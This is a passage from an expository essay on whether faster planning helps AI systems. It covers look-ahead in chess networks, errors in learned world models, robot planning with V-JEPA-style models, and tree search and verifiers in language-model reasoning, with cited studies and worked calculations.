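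The second test, *ablation*, sets selected numbers in the network to zero to see how its output changes. One part of the network has 4,096 entries, each controlling how much information passes between a pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues found that zeroing just the entry linking the third move's square to the first move's had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Information about a later move seems to travel back to the decision that depends on it.

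For the third test, researchers trained a *probe*, a small model, to predict the third move from the network's activations. It succeeded in up to 90% of the puzzles that the network solved. This shows that the activations contain information about the move but not that the network uses it, so the other two tests matter more.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. Cruz found effects from the fifth move in most types of puzzle and weaker ones from the seventh, which seemed close to the limit. In positions with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one often made the network switch to the other, so it apparently considers more than one line. Probes could partly predict the opponent's replies, but these replies had no significant direct effect when they went to squares not shared with other moves.

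This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. It doesn't show how often the network does so in ordinary games, because the researchers chose puzzles that have a single winning line and are difficult for weaker networks. It also doesn't show that the network runs anything like MCTS. MCTS keeps adding positions to its search for as long as it has time, whereas the network uses the same number of layers for easy and hard positions.

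Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on forced mates before its self-play training, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. Their results suggest how much accuracy a network loses by not searching. If the position after a correct first move is as hard as the average mate one move shorter, dividing the success rate at each mate length by the rate for mates one move shorter gives the accuracy of the first move alone.

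| Forced mate in | Whole solution correct | Implied accuracy of the first move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The first move of a long mate is therefore harder for the network to find, and the extra moves also give it more chances to make a mistake. Counting both players' moves, a mate in four ends on the seventh, which is about where Cruz found the limit of look-ahead in a different Leela network.

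Adding layers may not help much. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests with a fixed number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. The deepest network had narrower layers, so the result doesn't rule out gains from networks that are both deeper and larger.

### Winning moves that later layers discard

The network can also find the right move partway through its layers and then choose another. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. It played at 351 Elo with no layers, about 1,000 to 1,100 when stopped in the middle layers, and 2,268 with all of them. But in many puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, yet chose a different one after the last layer.

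The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual in them, but later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

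The preference for safety is useful in most games. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, removing this preference helped the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one position in which a Leela network misses a mate in one. White can give checkmate with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers trace the error to features that put too much weight on defence around White's g2 pawn.

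Very little search corrects most of these errors. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose, so comparing just those two positions would have been enough. The search that Leela uses in training put 93% of its visits on the winning move on average. So a short search can catch exceptions to the usual rule, which is where a network's first answer is least reliable.

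### Can a better network replace search?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from results like these. Some think the network accounts for almost all of the playing strength and a small search only corrects its occasional oversights. They think a larger network could learn whatever the search contributes, given perhaps ten to a thousand times as much computation. Others think strong play depends on search, and point out that AlphaGo Zero and MuZero were both much weaker at Go without it. The dispute began with the claim that neural networks can carry out tree search only extremely inefficiently.

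The first side is right that the network accounts for most of the program's strength, at least in Elo points. Leela's network is rated 351 with no layers and 2268 with all of them, and searching with 400 simulations raises the program to 2858. The network therefore supplies about three quarters of the total gain. But the version without search would still score less than 4% against the version with it.

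Better networks can also match some older programs that search. In a rough comparison across tournaments, Chessformer looking one move ahead (rated 2466) is about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (2470). But better networks have improved the programs that search too, so search still adds hundreds of rating points.

It is less clear that size alone would close the gap. In the ChessBench study, going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, or about 60 points per doubling. Going from 136 million to 270 million added only 40, with a margin of error of about 20. At 40 points per doubling, the network would need about ten more doublings, a thousandfold increase in size, to match its teacher. That is at the top of the first side's range. Jones's exchange rate for Hex gives a smaller figure, about 160 times as much training to do without 400 simulations.

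The quality of the network still matters when the search is large. Chessformer's policy was 278 Elo stronger than the older Leela network when both played without search. In the full program, its lead was 112 points with about 160,000 simulations per game and still 105 points with four times as many. Search seems to make up for some of the weaker network's errors, although the many draws between strong programs also shrink rating differences.

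Both sides tend to overlook that the strong searchless networks learned, directly or indirectly, from search. ChessBench contains the results of 24 years of Stockfish search. Chessformer learned from games played with hundreds of network evaluations per move. Miłosz and colleagues trained their network without search, but started from Chessformer. In all three cases, the planning moved from play to training. These networks show that a finished player can do without most of its search, but not that anyone could have built it without search.

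Faster planning would help developers produce this training material, but they need to produce it only once. Monroe and colleagues reused games from a 2024 training run, and their network was stronger than earlier ones largely because its design suited the chessboard. Planning speed was probably not the bottleneck in that project. It would matter more to a team that needed a stronger teacher or worked in a field where nobody had yet run the searches.

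## Errors in the model used for planning

A chess program can search millions of positions without mispredicting the result of a move, because it has the rules. A robot in a kitchen has no such rules, so it has to learn from data what happens when it pushes a cup. Some of its predictions will be wrong, and faster search doesn't correct them.

According to Moerland and colleagues, a learned model can be wrong because it has seen too little data or because the world is partly random. More data fixes only the first problem. Randomness is a particular problem for a network that predicts a single next state. Suppose the car ahead is equally likely to turn left or right at a fork. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the two, with the car driving straight into the barrier between the roads.

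A planner also tends to choose plans that the model overestimates, just as a search can favour moves that a value network overrates. Suppose all the candidate plans are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model overestimates the best-looking of 10 plans by 1.5 points, the best-looking of 100 by 2.5 and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2. In this case, a larger search raises the predicted value without improving the plan. If the plans' true values vary about as much as the errors, half of the apparent gain is real. This effect may partly explain why large searches with a learned model lowered scores in Hamrick and colleagues' maze tests.

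### How errors grow with the length of the plan

A learned model usually predicts one step at a time, so the planner feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that all predictions in a 50-step plan are right is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. For a 100-step plan, the probability is 37%, but it would be 90% if the error rate per step were 0.1% instead of 1%.

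Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a planner look about ten times as far ahead with the same reliability. By comparison, searching ten times as fast added 0.65 to 2.1 steps in the earlier chess calculation.

One wrong prediction doesn't always ruin a plan, so it is also useful to know how far off the plan's predicted value can be. Suppose a plan lasts $H$ steps, each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of getting each next state wrong. By the time of the reward at step $t$, the model has made $t-1$ predictions. The chance that it has gone wrong by then is at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$, and being wrong changes that reward by at most 1 point. Adding up all the steps gives

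$$|V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{true}}| \le \varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}$$

This is a simple version of a standard result called the simulation lemma. The possible error grows with the square of the horizon. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the value of a ten-step plan can be off by up to 0.45 points out of 10, and the value of a 100-step plan can be off by up to 49.5 points out of 100. For a plan with no fixed end and a discount factor $\gamma$, the bound is $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

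The same reasoning shows why a planner with a less accurate model should use a shorter horizon. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and the planner considers only the first $H$. It can lose up to $\varepsilon H(H-1)$ points on those steps, twice the bound above, because the model may overrate the plan the planner picks and underrate the best one. It can also lose up to $T-H$ points on the steps it ignores. For a long task, the combined worst-case loss is smallest when $H$ is about $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is about 50 steps with an error rate of 1% but only about 10 with an error rate of 5%. Because these are worst-case figures, the trend matters more than the exact numbers. A value network that estimates what happens after step $H$ reduces the loss from stopping early, which favours even shorter horizons.

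*HaM-World* (2026) reports the same trade-off in experiments that varied the horizon of a planner with a learned model on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as at the usual 6, and results on three of the four tasks were 9% to 86% worse. A faster computer would have produced the 20-step plans sooner but would not have improved them.

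Short planning horizons are often enough because the planner can observe the world again after every action. The new observation replaces the predicted state, so prediction errors from one decision don't carry over to the next. But a short horizon fails when a task requires actions whose benefits come only much later.

Developers cannot choose a model for planning by its next-step accuracy alone. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a small world model that learns from images, on the same long-distance navigation tasks. The version with the lowest one-step error planned worst. Its sharper predictions may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much of the past they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

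### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks the bottleneck for progress in AI is the lack of a good world model.

LeCun's first claim is that language models have no usable world model. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action". But *General agents need world models* proves that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a world model. LeCun could answer that today's agents aren't that capable, or that a model hidden in a network's weights is of little use if the system can't search with it.

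LeCun also holds that reasoning is a kind of search. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every word it writes, however hard the question. LeCun wants a system that proposes actions, predicts their results with a world model, scores the results against an objective and searches until it finds a good answer. He considers the written-out reasoning of current language models a poor substitute for this search. On this point he is close to those who want faster planning, since his system would need to search more on harder problems.

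The last premise is that the search should use an abstract representation. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict where every leaf on a tree will be. LeCun's alternative, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), turns each image into a set of numbers called a representation, and predicts the representation of what comes next. Training encourages the representation to keep what is predictable, such as the path of a thrown ball, and to leave out what is not, such as the exact position of each leaf. In a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun added that such systems should plan "possibly hierarchically".

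If he is right on the first point, faster planning would not help language models much, because they have no adequate model to plan with. The other two premises could be true even if he is wrong about language models.

### Do errors accumulate beyond repair?

LeCun has also used compounding errors as an argument against language models. They write one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off track, and nothing can bring it back, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

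$$(1-e)^n$$

With a per-token error rate of $e = 0.1\%$, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 0.005% of the time.

If errors are independent and permanent, a system with a 1% error rate per step solves 37% of 100-step problems. In practice, errors cluster in hard problems. If nine problems in ten cause no errors and the tenth causes an error at 10% of its steps, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but the system solves 90% of the problems.

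A system can also correct its mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of noticing and recovering. In the long run, it is off track about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10) = 9% of the time, however long the answer. But the system has to be able to notice the mistake, and some mistakes are permanent. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may realise its error immediately but be unable to undo it.

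If the argument about compounding errors worked, it would also count against LeCun's own proposal, because a world model that predicts far ahead feeds its predictions back into itself, as a language model does with its tokens. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, names accumulating errors as one reason why planning far ahead is difficult. Compounding errors are a good reason to build systems that check and correct themselves, but not a reason to prefer either design.

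### How a robot plans toward a picture

V-JEPA 2 is a JEPA that learned from internet video by filling in missing parts of clips. To use it for planning, Assran and colleagues froze the part that turns images into representations. They then trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the representation changes when a robot arm moves. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

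The robot's goal is a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that photograph, by minimising

$$E(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the current camera image, $z_g$ is that of the goal image, and $P$ is the representation the model predicts after actions $a_1$ to $a_T$. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Robot movements can take any size, so the planner can't list them all in a tree. It uses the *cross-entropy method* instead:

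1. It draws a set of random candidate plans from a bell curve.
2. It predicts the result of each plan and measures the distance to the goal.
3. It keeps the best candidates, then shifts and narrows the bell curve to fit them.
4. After several rounds, it takes the centre of the curve as its plan, carries out the first action, looks at the new camera image and starts again.

Suppose the goal is 10 cm to the right and the candidates are moves of −6, −1, 4, 9 and 13 cm. The best two are 9 and 13, so the next round draws its candidates from around 11 cm.

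In the timed tests, planning with V-JEPA 2 covered one action ahead, with 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds. These 8,000 predictions took 16 seconds on one graphics chip, or 500 per second. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model, which took four minutes to make 800 predictions, or about three per second.

The table compares these two planners with RoboJEPA, a larger successor to V-JEPA 2 from October 2026.

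| Planner | Goal images for pick-and-place | Grasping | Pick-and-place | Planning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmos | 3 | Cup 0%, box 20% | Cup 0%, box 0% | 4 minutes per action |
| V-JEPA 2 | 3 | Cup 65%, box 25% | Cup 80%, box 65% | 16 seconds per action |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 67% | 27% | Several seconds per multi-step plan |

The V-JEPA 2 figures are averages over two laboratories with ten trials in each, and the Cosmos figures come from one of those laboratories. The RoboJEPA figures come from a different setup, with a harder version of pick-and-place. People supplied V-JEPA 2 with pictures of the object in the gripper and of the object near its destination, while RoboJEPA was given only the final result.

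### Where speed was the limit

Speed was a practical limit for Cosmos. One pick-and-place attempt took over an hour, and Cosmos examined only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2. More candidates might have improved its results, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

V-JEPA 2 needs almost five minutes of planning for an attempt of 18 actions. That is too slow for most practical work and far too slow to catch a falling cup. But a cup on a table doesn't move while the planner works, so the delay doesn't make an attempt fail. Assran and colleagues describe failures from imprecise movements, such as missing the rim of the cup or not opening the fingers wide enough for the box. The model was also sensitive to the position of the camera, and they tried several positions before finding one that worked. A faster chip would have saved time without removing these sources of error.

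*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly what a better model can do. It trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and used the same planning settings for all of them on a real robot. Success generally rose with model size. From the second-largest model to the largest, it rose from 60% to 67% for grasping, from 30% to 50% for lifting and from 21% to 27% for pick-and-place. In a simulated kitchen, no model could push an object toward a target until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations.

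The researchers also reduced compounding errors in another simulated task, where the robot had to reach around a kitchen appliance. The first models were trained to predict only two steps from their own output, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. After the researchers extended this training to ten steps and added sharper images, prediction errors grew more slowly and the larger models reliably did better. With the smaller models, the robot still got stuck behind the appliance.

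Improving the model alone therefore made the robot more capable. The comparison on the real robot used the same search throughout, so we can't tell how much a larger search would have helped. Planning several steps ahead with the largest model already took several seconds on multiple GPUs, and larger models make each prediction slower. The planner sampled candidate movements uniformly from all possible ones. A policy network that suggested promising movements could probably avoid much of this computation.

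On simpler tasks, a small search can be enough. In Push-T, a common test, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. In *LeWAM* (2026), success on this task stopped rising after five rounds of refinement, and using more than eight candidate plans did not consistently improve it. The planner in *WA-JEPA* (2026) refines a single proposed plan instead of scoring many, and matched the 96% success rate reported for LeWorldModel.

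Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a network that controls a robot without planning, by turning camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts, twice RoboJEPA's rate, but never lifted an object when asked to. The researchers warn against comparing the two systems directly, because they were trained differently and received their goals in different forms.

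### Planning at several levels

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers planning one time step at a time a form of brute force and doubts that it will ever amount to common sense. People instead plan at several levels of abstraction, grouping many small actions into one imagined step.

Subgoals can make a search much smaller. Suppose a robot needs 12 steps to reach its goal and has three possible actions at each step, which gives $3^{12}$ = 531,441 possible sequences. If it first chooses three intermediate subgoals, with ten candidates for each, using a coarse model that predicts three steps at once, it has $10^3$ = 1,000 combinations to examine. Each of the four three-step stretches then has $3^3$ = 27 action sequences, which adds 108 possibilities, for a total of 1,108. Without subgoals, the robot would have to plan about 480 times as fast to finish in the same time.

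The saving depends on good subgoals. If the coarse model proposes a place that the robot can't reach, searching between subgoals won't find a way there. Hierarchy reduces compounding errors only if one coarse prediction is more reliable than the chain of fine predictions it replaces. Three fine predictions that are each correct 99% of the time are all correct about 97% of the time, so a coarse prediction that replaces them has to be correct more often than that.

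Researchers at Meta and several universities tested this idea in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). They added a second model that predicts further ahead and gives the original planner its next subgoal. Given only a picture of the final state, V-JEPA 2 alone failed every pick-and-place attempt, because the arm first has to move away from where the object should end up. With the second model, it succeeded in 70% of attempts with a cup and 60% with a box. The success rate for opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%.

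In simulation, the second level helped most when the goal was far away.

| Task | Distance to the goal | One level | Two levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The two-level planner could match or beat the one-level planner with as little as a third of the computation.

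Both of its levels use the same representation. LeCun originally proposed a hierarchy of JEPAs that predict over different time spans, an idea that *VJEPA* (2026) traces to 2022. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, implements this with a separate representation at each level, and each step covers twice as much time as a step on the level below. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs. Using three levels instead of one raised success from 18% to 73% and took less computation.

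Part of that gain came from a better measure of progress. In the lowest level's representation, the distance to the goal was almost the same everywhere except close to the goal, so it did little to guide the search. In the higher levels' representations, the distance fell steadily along the corridors. When Zhang and colleagues kept the planner at one level and changed only the distance measure, using the second level's representation, the success rate rose to 31%. Three levels with a shared representation had a little over half the success rate of the full system.

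More levels don't always help. In the same maze, adding a fourth level lowered average success to 63%. In Push-T, three levels did badly at any budget, probably because the recorded examples were too short to train the top level properly. H-JEPA has also improved planned movements on recordings of real robots, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet used it to control a real robot.

Long distances remain difficult even when the planner searches over learned skills, each lasting several steps, instead of single movements. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested both approaches in another maze for a four-legged robot. Planning with single movements almost never reached a goal two cells away. Planning with skills succeeded 71% to 90% of the time when the goal was one cell away, depending on the world model, but only 3% to 11% of the time when it was four cells away.

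These systems also lack some of the flexibility that Byrnes describes in people, who can build new levels of abstraction and change them while they plan. If the commuter finds the station closed, she can decide to borrow a neighbour's bicycle, even if she has never done so before. H-JEPA's levels, by contrast, have fixed time spans, which the researchers chose before training.

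## Search and long reasoning in language models

Unlike H-JEPA, a language model can reason in steps of varying length. One step can be a single sum or a whole strategy ("first prove the easy case"). The model can also keep working for as long as somebody pays for the tokens. Researchers use the term *test-time compute* for the computation a model does on a particular problem when somebody poses it, as opposed to the computation done in training. Increasing it is the most direct way to get more planning from a language model.

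### Three ways to work longer on a problem

One small puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once with ordinary arithmetic. The answer is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

The simplest way to use more computation is to have the model write many complete answers independently. A *verifier*, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct, then picks one. In this puzzle, the verifier can be a calculator.

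A second way is to build a tree of partial solutions. The model proposes a few first steps, such as 8 + 8 = 16 or 8 ÷ 3 = 2⅔, a verifier scores them, and the search continues from the most promising. Scoring an unfinished solution is much harder than checking a finished one. The verifier might well score 8 + 8 = 16 higher, since 16 + 3 × 3 = 25 is close to 24, but only 8 ÷ 3 = 2⅔ can lead to 24.

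The third way is one long chain of reasoning. For example, the model tries 8 + 8, writes that this doesn't seem to work, then goes back and tries a fraction. Developers teach this by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains that end in a correct answer, and the model learns for itself when to check a step or start again. LeCun regards such written reasoning as a poor substitute for search.

| Method | Action | Next state | Evaluation | Can it run in parallel? |
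| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many answers | A complete answer | None needed | Verifier on finished answers | Yes |
| Tree | The next step | The text so far plus that step | Verifier on partial solutions | Partly |
| Long chain | The next step, including going back | The text so far plus that step | The model's own written checks | No |

The world model is trivial in most of these systems. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), explains that the "environment" is usually just the growing text, so each step leads to exactly one next state, the existing text plus the new sentence. A robot's model can mispredict where a cup will land, but here almost all the uncertainty is in evaluating whether the new sentence brings the solution closer.

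Planning speed matters most when a model reasons in one long chain, because each token depends on the tokens before it. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 65,536 tokens takes about 11 minutes, and running separate chains on extra chips doesn't shorten that. Fifty independent answers, by contrast, take no longer than one if there are enough chips to generate them in parallel.

### How the verifier caps the gain

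If each answer a model writes has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that 50 independent answers include a right one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Sampling many answers could therefore make a weak model perform like a strong one, but only if someone can find the right answer among them.

Let the verifier accept every right answer and also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is right, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer is right is

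$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ = 5% and $f$ = 10%, this is 0.05/0.145, or 34%. More tries make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. The table gives the chance of ending up with a right answer.

| Answers drawn | Exact verifier | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers |
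| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 34% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 84% | 34% |

With 50 answers and the worst verifier, quadrupling the amount of search barely raises the success rate, while cutting false acceptances to 1% raises it from 34% to 80%. The verifier is therefore the bottleneck in that case. With an exact verifier and ten answers, the bottleneck would be the amount of search.

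Harder problems need better verifiers because a smaller share of the model's answers are right. If only one answer in a thousand is right and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer has a 9% chance of being right. As a rule of thumb, an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts is smaller than the share of all answers that are right.

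More search can even lower the success rate when a verifier scores the answers and the system picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 5% of answers are right, 94% are obviously wrong, and 1% are wrong but so persuasive that they score above the right ones. The system succeeds only if it draws at least one right answer and no persuasive wrong ones. With $n$ answers, the probability of this is $0.99^n - 0.94^n$, which rises to 59% at 35 answers and then falls to 13% at 200. Planners fail in the same way when they pick plans that their model overrates. Wei and colleagues report that this happens in practice when scores are only weakly related to correctness.

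The 92% figure also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If the model has a 10% chance per try on each of half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 50 tries per problem will solve only about half of all the problems, even with an exact verifier.

### Tree search with fallible judges

Chen, White and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest early test of this in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*. They had a language model with 13 billion parameters write database queries, and short Python programs to solve school maths problems. They compared three ways of using a judge. Re-ranking generates five complete programs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Iterative correction revises a program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds the program one line or clause at a time.

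They first simulated the judge by scoring with the known answers and flipping the score a set fraction of the time. With a judge that was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. It began to beat them when the judge was right about 90% of the time.

Real judges mostly fell short of that. GPT-4-Turbo, the best one tested, scored a correct program above an incorrect one in about 76% of pairs for the database tasks and 94% for the maths problems. (The simulated judge's accuracy was measured slightly differently.) Showing judges the results of running the program improved their accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but tree search with these judges performed barely better than re-ranking and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

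Most of that time went into finishing partial programs so that the judges had complete programs to score. The researchers tried skipping this step, but the judges did poorly at scoring unfinished programs. A faster computer would have removed the delay but not changed the accuracy.

These are old models, and tree search has done better elsewhere. In *LiTS*, Li and Tao (2026) gave a small language model 100 competition maths problems. It solved 17% with one chain of reasoning per problem. With two kinds of tree search, both guided by a model trained to score individual steps, it solved 37% and 39%. With a third kind, which broke each problem into sub-questions, it solved only 18% using a similar amount of search.

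The better trees used many more tokens than the single chains, though, and the most successful one used about 119 times as many. With that many tokens, the model could have written over a hundred separate answers to each problem, and the step scorer could have chosen among them. Without a comparison to that method, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tree rather than the extra tries.

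### Proposals that repeat one another

A search also needs different options to choose from, and language models aren't good at supplying them. In Li and Tao's crossword experiment, 81% of the proposals for the next word were duplicates, so only about 24 of the 127 calls to the model added anything. The program raised the randomness of the model's output whenever it detected a duplicate, but this didn't help much.

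The search scored proposals against the true answers, so poor judging can't explain its failures. The share of correct clues rose from 10% to 23%, but the search completed none of the 30 crosswords. Li and Tao conclude that when the possible actions are endless, a lack of variety in the proposals limits tree search more than the quality of the scores does.

Gumbel MuZero avoids repeated proposals by sampling moves without replacement from a fixed list. A language model has no such list and samples one token at a time, so two proposals may be worded differently and still suggest the same word for the same crossword clue. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, tree search raised success from 27% to 67%, but the program could also fall back on legal moves that the model hadn't proposed.

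I'm wary of calling variety, or anything else, the general bottleneck on this evidence. In the same paper, a tree search over database queries failed because the judge ranked long-winded, incorrect queries too highly. That test had only three examples, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the bottleneck differs between tasks.

Much of the computation in these trees is also avoidable. In *Chain-in-Tree*, Li (2025) observes that many steps in a solution are routine and have only one sensible continuation. The method therefore decides before each step whether to branch. In one version, a model judges directly whether branching is worthwhile. In the other, the model writes several possible next steps, and the search continues without branching if at least half of them agree.

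Branching only where it is needed can make the search tree much smaller. The commuter's full tree, with three options at each of five steps, had 363 nodes. If the first three steps are routine and only the last two need branching, 15 nodes are enough, with one for each routine step, three for the fourth step and nine for the fifth.

On two sets of maths problems, the first version cut tokens, model calls and running time by 75% to 85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. The second usually saved a lot too, but it was unstable in up to 4 of 14 settings because a few problems triggered extremely long reasoning steps. If the same 75% to 85% saving applied to a tree search that takes 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking, the search would still take 1.5 to 5 times as long as re-ranking. Like alpha-beta pruning, this method makes planning more efficient without a faster chip.

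### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to repeat AlphaZero's training loop with a language model, but the approach didn't scale. According to the company's 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its researchers split answers into steps, searched over the steps using MCTS guided by a value model, and trained both models on the answers that the search found.

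The researchers gave two reasons. The first is the number of possible continuations. Chess has a few dozen legal moves per position, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token continuations. They capped the number of branches at each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second is the difficulty they had in training a value model to judge unfinished reasoning reliably, because without one AlphaZero's training loop can't begin to improve the model.

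Training a model by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning avoids both difficulties. The model writes a single chain, so there are no branches to manage, and the reward depends mainly on the final answer, which a simple program can check against a known solution. This moves the exact checking into training, which then requires a supply of problems with checkable answers.

This is one team's report of one failed attempt, and such failures are hard to interpret. The team accepted that MCTS can improve answers at test time if a good value model already exists, but objected to using it for training. Still, the failure suggests that the obstacles were evaluation and the choice of branches, and searching the same tree faster wouldn't obviously have removed either.

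### Where the check is exact

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. In formal proof search, a language model proposes part or all of a proof. Lean computes what remains to be proved and reports any mistake, so both the world model and the check on a finished proof are exact. In the earlier formula, $f$ is practically zero, and more tries can't lower the quality of the proofs the search accepts.

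Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus combines a language model with Lean in this way. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*, the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results are formal statements drawn from seven problems, and that only four of those problems are unambiguously settled.

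One of the others, problem 741, shows a limit of exact checkers. It concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which can be defined in several ways. The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean guarantees that the proof fits the formal statement. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

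Lean also doesn't show whether an unfinished proof is close to complete, so most of the search still depends on the model's judgement. Formal proofs can also be very long. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean.

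Evolutionary program search relies on a different kind of exact check. The system keeps a pool of programs, has a language model alter the best ones, runs the new versions and keeps those with the highest scores. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works roughly like this. The computer can measure how good a candidate is, for instance by counting the steps an algorithm takes. Unlike Lean's check, the score also guides the search along the way, because it can reflect small improvements from one program to the next.

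The measurement may still fail to capture what people wanted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two mathematics benchmarks whose solutions are objects or formulas that a program can check. One accepts a formula if it matches a known number to high precision, so it needs an extra judge to reject answers that just write out the number. The other had to drop two problems in July 2026 because its checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. A system that tries thousands of candidates has many chances to find an unwanted answer that passes the check.

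Without automatic checking, people have to check the results. In the second round of First Proof, another test of AI systems on research mathematics, thirty experts refereed 39 written proofs, with two or three referees for each. A model that wrote proofs ten times as fast would mostly have increased the number of proofs waiting for review.

### Planning puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Tasks from classical planning, a branch of AI, are a good test of long reasoning. Each task formally defines the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. A typical task is to deliver packages with a fleet of trucks. Specialised planners solve such tasks by fast search with an exact model, but for years language models failed at even simple ones.

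*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that this is no longer true. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with a validation program. The language models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes on one processor core for each task. The researchers also ran the tasks with all names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

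| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

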